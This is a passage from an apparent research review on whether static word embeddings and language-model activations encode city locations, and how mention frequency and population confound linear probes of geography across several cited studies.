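| GloVe | 0.06 to 0.77 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Positive PMI | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Instance-based model | 0.83 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 |

The four standard methods mostly failed on the uniform corpora. Only 2 of their 24 maps were significantly better than chance, both with a correlation of 0.77 on the clustered map. Most of the other correlations are about what random layouts would produce, since twenty random points average about 0.3 with this kind of regression. On the distance-based corpora, 23 of the 24 maps were significantly better than chance.

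In the journal version of the paper, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2021) draw the strong conclusion that standard methods need direct co-occurrences between city names that mirror the distances between the cities. That is true of these corpora, but the statements contained almost no other information the methods could use. The standard methods largely ignore word order, and cities A and B each appear with "north_of" in one statement and "south_of" in its converse, so the counts cannot show which is farther north. The near and far statements show how central a city is, but not in which direction it lies. Real text about cities also contains words for climate, industry, rivers and local politicians.

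Evidence from real text points the other way. The symmetry paper tested the months of the year, whose vectors form a circle. It removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, and vectors of moderate length still formed the circle. The paper attributes this to the many other words whose use changes with the season. Cities could keep their positions in the same way if enough other words vary from region to region, though this experiment did not test cities.

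The circular map is the most useful for studying salience. On the random and clustered maps, mention frequency varies with location because favouring close pairs gives central cities more statements. In an evenly spaced circle, no city is more central than another, so all should have about the same number of mentions. GloVe and positive PMI still reproduced the circle with a correlation of 1.00. Differences in mention frequency cannot explain that result, so the co-occurrence of names can be enough to produce a very accurate map.

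The instance-based model succeeded on the uniform corpora because it uses the content of the statements. It stores each statement separately instead of merging them into one vector per word. To compare cities A and B, it goes through every other word, such as city C, and checks whether the statements linking A to C contain the same relation as those linking B to C. If A and B are near each other and far from C, both sets contain "far_from", which makes A and B similar. When it compares A and C using B, one set contains "near_to" and the other "far_from", which makes A and C dissimilar.

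Repeating a statement only adds copies of the same relation, so it does not change the match. The model's maps therefore depend very little on how often a pair of cities occurs together. But the model needs statements relating nearly every pair, and newspapers rarely have reason to report, for example, that Fresno is far from Charlotte. In real text, many of these statements would be missing for obscure cities, so mention frequency would matter again.

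### Controlling the text or correcting the counts

Generating the corpus avoids several weaknesses of statistical correction. Avery and colleagues set the mention frequency themselves, so they did not have to estimate it from ambiguous names. Equal mentions also rule out nonlinear effects of frequency, which partial correlation would miss. Finally, they did not risk removing real evidence of location along with salience.

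But an artificial corpus can show only what a method is able to do. The perfect circle proves that the method can produce a map without differences in mention frequency, but the east–west axis of the New York Times map may still partly rank cities by coverage.

The uniform corpora also equalized two things at once: how often each city was mentioned and how often each pair co-occurred. A cleaner test of salience, which Avery and colleagues did not run, would make some cities ten times as frequent while keeping the ratio of each pair's co-occurrences to the number expected by chance unchanged. Apart from sampling noise, a map based on PMI should then stay the same, while one based on raw counts should pull the frequent cities together.

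Researchers could also edit real text, for example by deleting passages until every city has the same number of mentions, but none of the map studies described here did so. The New York Times sample is too small for this because it mentions Virginia Beach only twice, so every other city would have to be cut to two mentions. A much larger collection, or a list without the least-mentioned cities, would make it practical.

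### Chinese and Middle Eastern cities

Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, applied the 2009 method to other languages. For China, they used about 15,000 paragraphs from Chinese books on history, philosophy, fiction and other subjects. The resulting map of 48 cities correlated 0.57 with the real map, and its first axis correlated 0.64 with latitude. For the Middle East, they used about 28,000 paragraphs of Arabic, and the map of 50 cities correlated 0.53 with the real one.

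They did not control for mention frequency or population in either map. They reported that the two correlated at 0.47 for the Chinese cities and 0.61 for the Middle Eastern ones, but treated this as a separate finding about how language reflects city size. They also randomly paired the text-derived positions with real positions 1,000 times, which gave an average correlation of only 0.13. This rules out chance as an explanation for the maps' accuracy, but not salience, because random pairing also breaks any link between how often a city is mentioned and where it is.

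The paper gives each city's position on the text map but not its number of mentions, so a partial correlation controlling for mention frequency is again impossible. But a rough check for population is possible, because the Chinese table seems to list the cities from largest to smallest, beginning with Shanghai, Beijing and Chongqing. The larger half of the cities lies on average 2.3 degrees farther north than the smaller half. Controlling for which half a city belongs to lowers the correlation between the first axis and latitude only from 0.64 to 0.63. Population and mentions correlate at just 0.47, so this check is weak evidence about the effect of mention frequency.

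A mistake in the same table matters more. The characters for Rongcheng refer to a city in the northern province of Shandong, but the coordinates are those of another Rongcheng in the far south. The text map had correctly placed the city in the north. Correcting its latitude raises the correlation from 0.64 to 0.70.

Salience is a more serious concern for the Middle Eastern map. The paper describes the cities as belonging to Arabic-speaking countries, but 19 of the 50 in its table are in Iran and 2 are in Afghanistan. The map's second axis, which correlates 0.57 with longitude, places all 19 Iranian cities on one side of zero and all 29 cities in Arab countries on the other. Iran lies to the east, so this split alone produces a correlation with longitude. Calculated from the printed positions, the correlation is −0.07 among the Iranian cities and −0.19 among the Arab ones, so the axis does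 not order either group from west to east.

Arabic books and news presumably mention Hamadan and Yazd less than Damascus and Baghdad, so the axis could reflect either the amount of coverage or words that writers use mainly about Iran. Mention counts might not be enough to tell which, because if nearly all the Iranian cities are rare in Arabic text, correcting for frequency would erase most of the split whatever caused it, as with the British and Bolivian towns.

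### Middle-earth and word embeddings

*Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) predicts the longitude and latitude of cities in Middle-earth from co-occurrences in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Its abstract mentions no control for frequency or population. Tolkien's plot can bias the text toward one region, even though newspaper markets cannot. The main characters travel broadly from the north-west to the south-east, so neighbouring places tend to appear in neighbouring chapters, and the places where the characters stay longest probably get the most mentions. If those places lie mostly toward one end of the journey, mention frequency will correlate with location.

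In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) used static embeddings of 25 European capitals in eight languages. They calculated each city's "linguistic latitude" as its cosine with the word "North" minus its cosine with "South", and did the same for longitude with "East" and "West". Unlike multidimensional scaling, this method shows directly which way is north. Real latitude explained 24% of the variance in linguistic latitude, and real longitude explained 10% of that in linguistic longitude.

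Gatti and colleagues report no control for the frequency or population of the capitals, but their subtraction cancels part of any frequency effect. If a famous capital has higher cosines with all common words, its cosines with "North" and "South" rise together and the difference stays the same. The effect would not cancel if the two direction words differed in frequency. For example, if frequent words have similar vectors and writers use "West" more than "East", famous capitals will come out too far west.

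Gatti and colleagues also asked 43 Italian students which of two Italian cities was farther north. Differences in linguistic latitude predicted response times slightly better than differences in real latitude (7% of the variance versus 5%), while real latitude better predicted whether answers were correct. Familiarity could contribute to the response-time result, since people may respond faster to names they see often. If the most familiar cities also have extreme linguistic latitudes, the text-based measure would gain an advantage unrelated to geography. The researchers controlled for other language-based predictors, but they do not state in the main article whether mention frequency was among them.

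## Whether frequency and population can be read from the same vectors as location

Salience can confound a coordinate probe only if the vectors encode it. Simple edits to the training text show that static embeddings encode word frequency. The evidence that language-model activations do so is less direct, and the evidence for population is weaker than the published scores suggest.

### Vector length

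In plain tables of word counts, a frequent word has a longer vector than a rare synonym (*From Frequency to Meaning*, 2010). Learned embeddings are harder to judge, because frequent words also differ from rare ones in meaning. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) separated frequency from meaning by editing 482 million words of Wikipedia. They replaced each occurrence of "protestant" with one of several invented words, chosen at random so that the first got half the occurrences, the second a quarter, and so on. The invented words therefore had nearly the same contexts, but their frequencies ranged from about 200 to 6,700. They did the same with "the" and seven other words, including "kong", which presumably comes mostly from Hong Kong.

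They trained a CBOW embedding on the edited text. For every word, the vectors grew longer roughly linearly with frequency. To make this effect easier to see, they had switched off subsampling, a common step that skips many occurrences of very frequent words. The effect may be weaker in ready-made embeddings.

Vector length also depends on how consistently writers use a word. In a second experiment, Wilson and Schakel kept the frequency constant but scattered some of the occurrences at random through the text, and the vectors became shorter. A name with several meanings, such as Phoenix, might therefore have a shorter vector than an equally frequent name with only one.

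A vector's length affects a linear probe's estimate even if the probe gives no weight to frequency itself. In the snow-and-palms example, the probe started at 40 degrees and the place's vector added 7. A vector twice as long would add 14 and put the same place at 54 degrees. By lengthening vectors, frequent mention would push northern places too far north and southern places too far south.

A probe can also use length as a proxy for location if the city vectors share a component. They seem to in the Word2Vec embeddings that Liétard and colleagues probed, where cities in different countries had an average cosine of 0.24. A longer vector contains more of the shared component, so a latitude probe that gives that component positive weight will place frequently mentioned cities farther north. Scaling every vector to length 1 stops both effects only to the extent that frequency affects length alone.

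### Why scaling to unit length is not enough

Frequency also affects direction. In the same experiment, the rarer a version of "the" was, the lower the cosine between its vector and that of the most frequent version, although all the versions had the same contexts. The other words showed the same trend. Wilson and Schakel also cite an earlier experiment in which a simple classifier could tell very rare words from all others using only the direction of their vectors.

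Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias*, measured how word frequency affects cosines. They trained three common kinds of static embedding (skip-gram, GloVe and fastText) on English Wikipedia, grouped the words by frequency and averaged the cosines of 500 random pairs for each combination of groups. Pairs of very frequent words had the highest average cosines. This could have been because frequent words really are more alike in meaning.

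Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in Wikipedia into random order and retrained the embeddings. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its context, so no pair of words should be more similar than any other. Yet frequent words had high cosines with each other. The result held in all 78 combinations of settings they tried, and also when they used distance instead of cosine.

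They then scaled skip-gram vectors to unit length and ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors differ most. The top two directions closely followed word frequency in the ordinary embedding, and did so even more strongly in the shuffled one. Scaling to unit length therefore does not remove the frequency signal. But a list of cities covers a much narrower range of frequencies than a whole vocabulary, so frequency probably accounts for less of the variation among city vectors.

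In the shuffled skip-gram embedding, rare words also had low cosines with each other. Such a pattern could distort layouts like those Louwerse and Zwaan made with latent semantic analysis, although Valentini and colleagues did not test that method.

Another experiment by Valentini and colleagues bears on the "linguistic latitude" of Gatti and colleagues, which is a city's cosine with "North" minus its cosine with "South". The experiment used a common measure of gender bias, a word's cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he". Valentini and colleagues deleted sentences containing "he" until the word occurred 10,000 times instead of about 12 million. In GloVe, frequent words moved toward "she", now the more frequent of the two, and rare words moved toward "he". When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". If "North" and "South" differ in frequency, the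 same effect could shift famous capitals relative to obscure ones. In fastText, reducing "he" moved words of all frequencies in the same direction, which would distort the order of the cities much less.

### Activations in language models

A language model also has to account for frequency, because common words are usually better guesses for the next word. *Adam's Law* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that BERT and GPT-2, early language models from Google and OpenAI, store word frequencies in the bias terms of their output layer. These are fixed numbers that raise or lower each word's score in every context. They are not part of the activations, though, and they apply to the next word, not to the city name the model has just processed.

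Other studies found traces of frequency in the vectors themselves. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes 2021 research that found rare words in more identifiable but less diverse regions of BERT's embedding space. A probe could presumably use this difference to tell rare words from common ones.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) tried to reconstruct prompts from a language model's activations and failed most often on tokens such as "the", "and" and "of". The paper attributes this to the starting vectors of very common tokens, which crowd together and point in nearly the same direction. The failures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because common tokens occur most often in the prompts and would account for the most failures even if every token were equally hard to recover.

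Cosines between words in context also depend on frequency, but in the opposite direction from cosines between static embeddings. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words. Each doubling of frequency lowered the cosine by 0.011 or 0.02, depending on the regression, so a sixteenfold difference would lower it by 0.04 to 0.08. Liétard and colleagues found that the average cosine in BERT was 0.83 for cities in the same country and 0.77 for cities in different countries, a difference of 0.06. Frequency could therefore affect a map made from BERT's cosines about as much as national borders do, though the comparison is rough because the regressions did not use city names.

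*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied relations between pairs of words, such as a country and its capital. A model represents a relation linearly if a single linear formula can turn the vector of the first word into that of the second. The paper found that such formulas start to work once the words have occurred together often enough in training. How well the formulas work also roughly predicts how often individual terms occur in the training text, even for a model whose training text is secret. The researchers made these predictions from many pairs of words, not from one name's activation.

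None of this work measured how well a probe can read a place's mention frequency from the activation at the last token of its name. Token frequency is a poor substitute because most names have several tokens, as did 97% of the names that Barenholtz later gave to the language model Pythia. An obscure town's name might end in the common token "ville". The starting vector of "ville" can reflect how often that token occurs, but only later layers could add information about the town.

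### Population in 3,527 cities

Liétard and colleagues trained linear probes and small neural networks with 100 hidden units to predict both coordinates and population from the same vectors. For BERT, they put each city into three short sentences, such as "She moved to X", and averaged the activations for the city's name over the last four layers. For Word2Vec, they used 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News text.

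They scored each probe against a control. The control was a probe of the same kind, trained after randomly reassigning the coordinates or populations among the places, so that it had nothing real to learn. They call the resulting measure probe error reduction:

probe error reduction = 1 − (error of the probe / error of the control)

For example, when the neural network predicted cities' locations from their Word2Vec vectors, its average error was 2,612 km, compared with 7,825 km for its control. The error reduction is 1 − 2,612/7,825, or about 0.67. It would be 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one no better than its control.

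| Vectors and probe | City coordinates | City population | Country coordinates | Country population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, linear | 0.498 | 0.628 | 0.395 | −0.242 |
| Word2Vec, neural network | 0.666 | 0.507 | 0.570 | 0.618 |
| BERT, linear | 0.454 | 0.539 | 0.394 | 0.116 |
| BERT, neural network | 0.479 | 0.694 | 0.424 | 0.590 |

The scores for city population and city coordinates are not directly comparable, because Liétard and colleagues measured coordinate errors in kilometres but squared the population errors. Halving every error gives a reduction of 0.5 in kilometres but 0.75 in squared error. Population has the higher score in three of the four rows, but taking the square root of its error ratio puts it on roughly the same scale as the coordinates. The four city population scores then fall to 0.39, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.45, each lower than the corresponding coordinate score.

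Scoring a probe against its own control creates another problem, because the score also rises when the control gets worse. On BERT, the neural network probe had a larger average error for city coordinates than the linear probe (4,195 km versus 3,780 km), but it scored higher because its control was also worse.

For country populations, this makes some of the scores misleading. A control trained on shuffled populations should on average do no better than guessing the mean. The best control in the paper had a squared error of 17,810 (with populations in millions), so guessing the mean should do at least that well. BERT's linear probe had an error of 26,583. Its error reduction was 0.116, but if all the probes used the same countries, its R² was at most about −0.5. Under the same assumption, the neural network's score of 0.59 for BERT corresponds to an R² of at most 0.08.

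Liétard and colleagues do not report the underlying errors for city populations, so the same check is impossible for those results. The controls were probably less extreme, because the probes were trained on about 2,800 cities. In ordinary regression with 300 features and that many cities, a target unrelated to the vectors would give an R² of only about −0.12.

A few giant cities may also dominate the population scores. The cities range from Worcester, with 101,000 people, to Shanghai, with 27 million, and Liétard and colleagues do not mention taking logarithms of the populations. If the average city had 600,000 inhabitants, predicting that average for Shanghai would add as much squared error as predicting it for more than 4,000 cities of a million people. A probe could therefore score well by identifying a handful of megacities, even if it couldn't rank the rest. The results are reasonable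 evidence that city vectors contain something related to size, but they don't show how much.

### Two earlier regressions

In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used skip-gram vectors of 1,000 numbers to predict hundreds of facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities. They measured how far each prediction was from its correct place in a ranking of all the countries, instead of using R². A score of 0.1 means the typical prediction was off by a tenth of the list's length, so lower is better.

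| Country attribute | Prediction from vectors | Guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Numeric ISO country code | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Date founded | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The vectors predict a country's population rank with an error of 0.25, which is about what always guessing the middle of the list would score, since half of all countries lie within a quarter of the list from the middle. Guessing the mean population scored 0.42 because China and India pull the mean far above the population of a typical country. ISO codes are arbitrary numbers spread fairly evenly over their range, so their mean falls near the middle of the list, and guessing it scored 0.23.

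By that standard, using the vectors to rank countries by population was no better than a guess that ignored the vectors. The vectors may still contain information about population, because the model could have ranked the countries correctly but made most of its predictions too high. The location score of 0.07 is far better than any constant guess would achieve. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the vectors capture absolute quantities less well than what writers tend to discuss, such as whether a country is rich.

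They report no separate score for city population, only an average over all 211 numeric city attributes. Distances calculated from the predicted city coordinates correlated 0.88 with the real distances, so city locations were clearly recoverable.

*Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues, 2017) tested only the prediction of coordinates, although Barenholtz's later version cites it, together with Gupta and colleagues' paper, as predicting population. Konkol and colleagues scaled all the vectors to unit length before fitting the probe. The best embedding, made with latent semantic analysis, still placed 316 test cities with an average error of 1,437 km, compared with about 10,000 km for random placement. Vector length is therefore not necessary for a fairly good map.

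Konkol and colleagues' choice of training cities may also have reduced the influence of salience. They picked 124 cities that covered the world evenly and had the highest mention frequency in Wikipedia. If all the training cities are well known, a probe can learn little from differences in frequency, and anything it did learn from them would probably make its predictions worse for the more obscure test cities. Konkol and colleagues do not report how much frequency varied within the training set, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also plotted the errors of the latent semantic analysis map against the number of times Wikipedia mentions each city and found no clear relation.

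### Population as a negative control on 100 cities

The first version of Barenholtz's paper, from March 2026, came to the opposite conclusion about population. It trained linear probes on 300-dimensional GloVe and Word2Vec vectors for 100 cities, using a table of their coordinates, populations and other attributes. The R² for coordinates ranged from 0.66 to 0.87. For population it was −2.96 with one embedding and −1.77 with the other. The paper treated population as a negative control, a property that should not be decodable if probes respond only to what shapes the use of words. The failure seemed to show that a probe could not recover arbitrary facts about a city.

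An R² of −2.96 means that the probe's squared errors were almost four times as large as those from guessing the mean for every city, so its predictions were far from the mean and badly wrong. A missing signal does not normally produce a score this negative. If the vectors contained nothing about population, a sufficiently regularized probe would predict roughly the mean for every city and score about 0.

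This can easily happen with about 80 training cities and 300 features. The probe has more weights than cities, so it can normally fit any 80 populations exactly, even random ones. Ridge regression, which Barenholtz used, limits this overfitting by penalizing large weights. The penalty favours patterns that account for much of the variation among the vectors. Differences between countries and climates are probably such patterns, which would explain why 80 cities are enough to learn coordinates. Population may depend on subtler differences that the probe can't distinguish from noise with so few examples.

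The test set of about 20 cities adds to the uncertainty, because R² depends on how much those cities happen to differ in population. If three test cities have 2, 3 and 4 million people and each prediction is off by 1.5 million, R² is −2.4. With populations of 1, 10 and 19 million, the same errors give an R² of 0.96. Having a few megacities in the training set and none in the test set could therefore be enough to produce a very poor score.

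Other results support this explanation. Liétard and colleagues had about 35 times as many training cities and found some population signal in vectors of the same kind. The 100-city analysis also failed to recover GDP per person, which was one of the country attributes that Gupta and colleagues predicted best. They had only about 100 training countries for it, so the 100-city analysis may have failed because of the vectors, the probe or the choice of places as well as the sample size. Barenholtz acknowledged that a negative R² shows only that these probes could not reliably recover a property from this sample, not that the property is absent. The later version of the paper dropped the analysis.

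The negative control still shows that a linear probe trained on 80 examples can learn cities' locations much more easily than their populations. This suggests that the coordinate probe's accuracy did not come mainly from population, since the same kind of probe could not learn population from those cities.

### A founding date that region could explain

The 100-city table also included each city's founding year, which the probes predicted with an R² of about 0.26. Geography could produce this result even if the vectors contained no history. Cities in the Americas and Australia are mostly younger than cities around the Mediterranean, so a probe can estimate the founding year fairly well from the region.

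An invented example shows that the effect is large enough. Suppose half of the cities are in the Americas, with an average founding date of 1700 and a standard deviation of 100 years. The other half are elsewhere, with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 1,400 years. Predicting each city's founding date from its group's average alone gives an R² of 0.27.

A number can be decodable from word vectors just because it depends on location, as with the calling codes in Gupta and colleagues' data. Few writers discuss calling codes, yet the vectors predicted them well, because codes beginning with 2 are mostly in Africa, those beginning with 3 are in southern and eastern Europe, and those beginning with 4 are in western and northern Europe. The ISO codes, which follow the alphabet, were not predictable.

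Within-group correlation could separate the two explanations for founding dates by showing whether the probe orders cities correctly within a single region. With 20 test cities spread around the world, most regions would have too few for a useful answer.

### What decodable population implies about the coordinate probe

A probe could be predicting a city's population from information about its location. If the cities on the list tend to be larger in some countries than in others, a probe can recognise the country and predict the average size of its listed cities. Liétard and colleagues did not test whether their probes could rank cities by population within a country, so their scores do not establish that the vectors contain a separate signal for size.

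Even if the vectors do encode frequency and population, a coordinate probe benefits only to the extent that these correlate with the coordinate. In the Wall Street Journal, for instance, the correlation between log mentions and longitude is 0.33, so a linear probe that could read only mention frequency would reach an R² of about 0.11. The correlation could be stronger in a worldwide list, especially with English text, but it would have to exceed 0.8 to produce an R² of 0.66 by itself.

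A confound that meets both conditions can still contribute little. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether the code the model was about to write would be correct. The score was the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Prompt length, an obvious confound, scored 0.657 alone, and the probe scored 0.881. After Di Cicco subtracted the linear effect of prompt length from the activations, the probe still scored 0.842.

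Conversely, a failure to decode population would not rule out salience as a confound. How often a name occurs directly affects the training of its embedding, while population affects it only through what people write. Las Vegas and El Paso show how far name frequency and population can diverge. The experiments with edited and shuffled text found a frequency signal that doesn't depend on any facts about the words, and a coordinate probe could use that signal even if it contained no information about population.

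## Why well-covered places and people are located more accurately

How often a town is mentioned can affect how accurately a probe locates it, even if mention frequency doesn't indicate where the town is. In this invented example, a probe predicts the longitudes of two famous towns and two obscure ones.

| Town | Mentions | True longitude | Predicted longitude | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10° east | 12° east | 2° |
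| B | 10,000 | 50° east | 48° east | 2° |
| C | 10 | 10° east | 22° east | 12° |
| D | 10 | 50° east | 38° east | 12° |

The famous pair of towns and the obscure pair both have an average longitude of 30 degrees, so mention frequency is unrelated to longitude. A probe that used only frequency would predict 30 for every town and have an R² of 0, and correcting for frequency would leave the map unchanged. But the map's R² is 0.99 for the famous towns, only 0.64 for the obscure ones, and 0.82 for all four together.

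The probe puts the obscure towns too close to the middle of the map. This typically happens when vectors contain little evidence of location, because predictions near the mean keep the squared error down. In ordinary linear regression, predictions lie on average only R² times as far from the mean as the true values. Places 60 degrees from the mean are therefore predicted about 30 degrees too close to it when R² is 0.5, and about 6 degrees too close when R² is 0.9.

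*Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (2022) compared BERT's vectors for country names and found that those of rarely mentioned countries, which tend to be poor, were more similar to the vectors of other countries. If these vectors really are less distinct, a probe has less information for locating the countries. But frequency explained only 9% of the variance in average similarity, and some of that effect may come from the measure, because *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* found that cosine understates how similar frequent words are.

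### How unevenly English text covers the world

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that 51.3% of 175,000 randomly chosen pages from C4, a large collection of English web text, were hosted in the United States. Relative to the US total, India hosted 3.4% as many pages, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. The sample therefore had about 27 pages hosted in Nigeria and about 90,000 in the United States.

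Many sites use servers abroad, so these figures probably understate how much Nigerians and Pakistanis write. *AboutMe* (2024) avoided this problem by searching websites' self-descriptions for place names, which linked 63.2% of the sites to at least one country. Most of the sites still belonged to the United States or the United Kingdom. Both studies measured where text comes from, but a map depends on which places the text mentions, and American newspapers also write about Lagos.

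### Errors by place in the Pythia models

Godey and colleagues counted mentions of places and compared the counts with a probe's errors. They used Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset of 39,504 places. For each place, they asked a language model "Where is X in the world?" and probed the activation at the last token of the name. They held out 20% of the places for testing. For most of their error analysis they used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the Pile, a public, searchable collection of text.

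The error for each place was the squared difference between its predicted and true coordinates. To estimate coverage, Godey and colleagues searched 3.5 million documents from the Pile for country names and found 15 million matches, covering 98% of the countries. Each place therefore has its country's count, which is the same for Paris as for a French village. Some counts are also too high, since "Georgia" can mean the US state and "Guinea" occurs in "Papua New Guinea".

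Errors were smaller for places in frequently mentioned countries, but the correlation was mild, and it was not significant in the smallest model. Errors were also larger farther south, though this tendency weakened slowly as model size increased. The Pythia model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had its largest errors in Oceania, South Asia and South America. A place's population was not correlated with error.

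The larger errors in the south may partly reflect where the dataset's places are, not only how much text covers them. Barenholtz's version of the same dataset has 9,614 places in Europe and 9,953 in the Americas, but only 3,526 in Oceania and 2,406 in Africa. The average place almost certainly lies well north of the equator, so a probe that pulls its predictions toward the mean will put southern places too far north, however much text there is about them. This would also explain why the correlation with latitude weakened in larger models, whose probes have a higher R² and so pull places less toward the mean.

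The probe also has fewer African places to learn from. Barenholtz tested an extreme case by training probes without any places from one continent. With Africa left out, the probe on Llama-2-7B had a median latitude error of 19.5 degrees there, compared with a median error of about 3 degrees for the whole world when it was trained on places from every continent. Some of the unevenness that Godey and colleagues found could therefore come from the list of training places rather than the language model.

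A better test of coverage would count mentions of each place and compare places within the same country. Konkol and colleagues found no clear effect from how often a city was mentioned, but they tested only static embeddings.

### Why population and mention counts give different results

Godey and colleagues also found that more populous countries are mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.52. Mentions correlate with accuracy, but population does not. They concluded that demography affects the text but not the model's representations, and that only a minority of people benefit from the model's better geographical knowledge.

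The three results don't conflict. The correlation of 0.52 concerns the populations of countries, while the comparison with error used the population of each place. The two can differ greatly, as with a small village in India.

Weak correlations also shrink when they form a chain. Suppose country mentions had a correlation of −0.2 with error. A country's population has a correlation of 0.52 with its mentions, so if mentions were the only link between population and error, those two would have a correlation of 0.52 × −0.2, or about −0.10. If a place's population had a correlation of 0.1 with its country's population, its correlation with error would be only −0.01, which is too small to detect even with the nearly 8,000 places in the test set.

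Like Liétard and colleagues, Godey and colleagues do not mention taking logarithms of the population figures, so a few megacities may largely determine the result. The lack of a correlation is therefore weak evidence that a place's size makes no difference, and weak support for the conclusion about who benefits.

### What changes with model size

R² rose with model size in every family Godey and colleagues tested. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which could by themselves make probing easier. To check this, Godey and colleagues lengthened each vector by repeating it, and the scores fell slightly. This check is weak because a repeated vector contains no new patterns for the probe to fit. More convincingly, Barenholtz compressed the activations of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B to 300 numbers each. This lowered R² by only 0.01 or 0.02, so Llama-2-7B's advantage does not come from its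 longer vectors.

Godey and colleagues measured how unevenly errors were distributed across countries using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is half the average difference between two countries' errors, divided by the average error. (The formula printed in the paper omits the half, which does not affect the trend.) The coefficient is 0 if all countries have the same error and approaches 1 if a single country accounts for all of it. As the models grew, errors fell on every continent but the Gini coefficient rose, so Godey and colleagues concluded that larger models are more geographically biased.

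Because the coefficient measures relative differences, it can rise while the worst-placed countries improve greatly. A study of a different kind of recall shows how. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were. In their main analysis, of 16 models, the following formula explained 60% of the variance in quality:

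quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = α log P + β log S + γ

P is the number of parameters in the model, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as a proxy for the amount of training text about it. The table applies the formula to a rare topic and a common one whose values of x differ by 2. The error is 1 minus the quality.

| Invented model | Error, rare topic | Error, common topic | Difference | Gini coefficient |
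|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Medium | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Large | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The small model gets almost everything wrong, so its errors on the two topics are nearly equal. The medium model has learned much more about the common topic than the rare one. The large model has nearly caught up on the rare topic, and the difference in error is back to 0.10, but the Gini coefficient is highest here because the error on the rare topic is more than six times the error on the common one.

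A rising Gini coefficient may therefore mean only that models learn well-covered places first. Telling whether obscure places are catching up requires looking at the errors themselves. In the Pythia models, the differences between continents did not shrink significantly, which resembles the step from small to medium more than the step from medium to large. The comparison is loose because recalling references is a different task from placing towns. Smith and colleagues also note that their data fit the formula but do not rule out others.

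### Frequency and linear representations

A linear probe can also misplace an obscure town because the model stores its location in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* measured how much text it takes for a model to represent a relation linearly. Merullo and colleagues studied 24 factual relations, such as that between a person and their mother, in three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

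For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear formula. The formula turns the subject's vector from a middle layer, such as the vector for Miles Davis, into the vector from which the model produces the answer, "trumpet". They then used the formula to edit the subject's vector to try to make the model answer "guitar" instead. They call the share of edits that worked "causality" and use it to measure how well the linear formula describes the relation.

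Two of the models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, come with a record of their training text in its original order, so Merullo and colleagues could count how often each subject and its answer had occurred together by each of eight points in training. Causality had a 0.82 correlation with these counts, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject alone and 0.59 for mentions of the answer alone. How often two terms occur together therefore seems to matter more than how famous either one is.

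The paper treats average causality above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear. Average causality passed that level once the pairs in a relation had occurred together in the training data an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This held whether the model reached the threshold early or late in training. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to tell.

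These thresholds describe whole relations, so a town with 900 mentions could still appear on the map. The correlation also does not prove that mentions cause linearity. Testing that would have required retraining the models on altered text, which was too expensive. For eight commonsense relations, such as a fruit and its colour, the correlation was only 0.42.

Stars and their constellations are an exception. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average, and causality was 44%, but OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples. The model had learned most of these facts in a form that the linear formula did not capture. A linear probe could likewise fail on obscure towns whose location the model can state correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark found that nonlinear probes scored little better than linear ones, but they tested them on fairly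 well-known places, where this problem would be least common.

It is unclear whether the thresholds apply to coordinates or dates. The method tests whether a formula leads to the right word, so it would treat a year as a word and not as a point on a timeline. Writers also rarely state a town's latitude, so it isn't obvious which pairs of terms to count. The closest equivalent is probably the pairing of a place with its country, since the country largely determines the place's coordinates. The 24 relations included landmarks and their countries, but the paper does not test whether the landmarks' coordinates become readable at the same threshold.

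### Places and people with and without a Wikipedia vector

Barenholtz compared better-known and less-known items directly, but only as a side check. Some of his tests used Wikipedia2Vec, a static embedding with a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. It had vectors for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. To test whether these items were easier to predict, he trained probes on the other kinds of vectors, using all the training items, and scored items with and without a Wikipedia2Vec vector separately.

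| R² on test items | Places with a Wikipedia vector (latitude / longitude) | Places without | Figures with (year of death) | Figures without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
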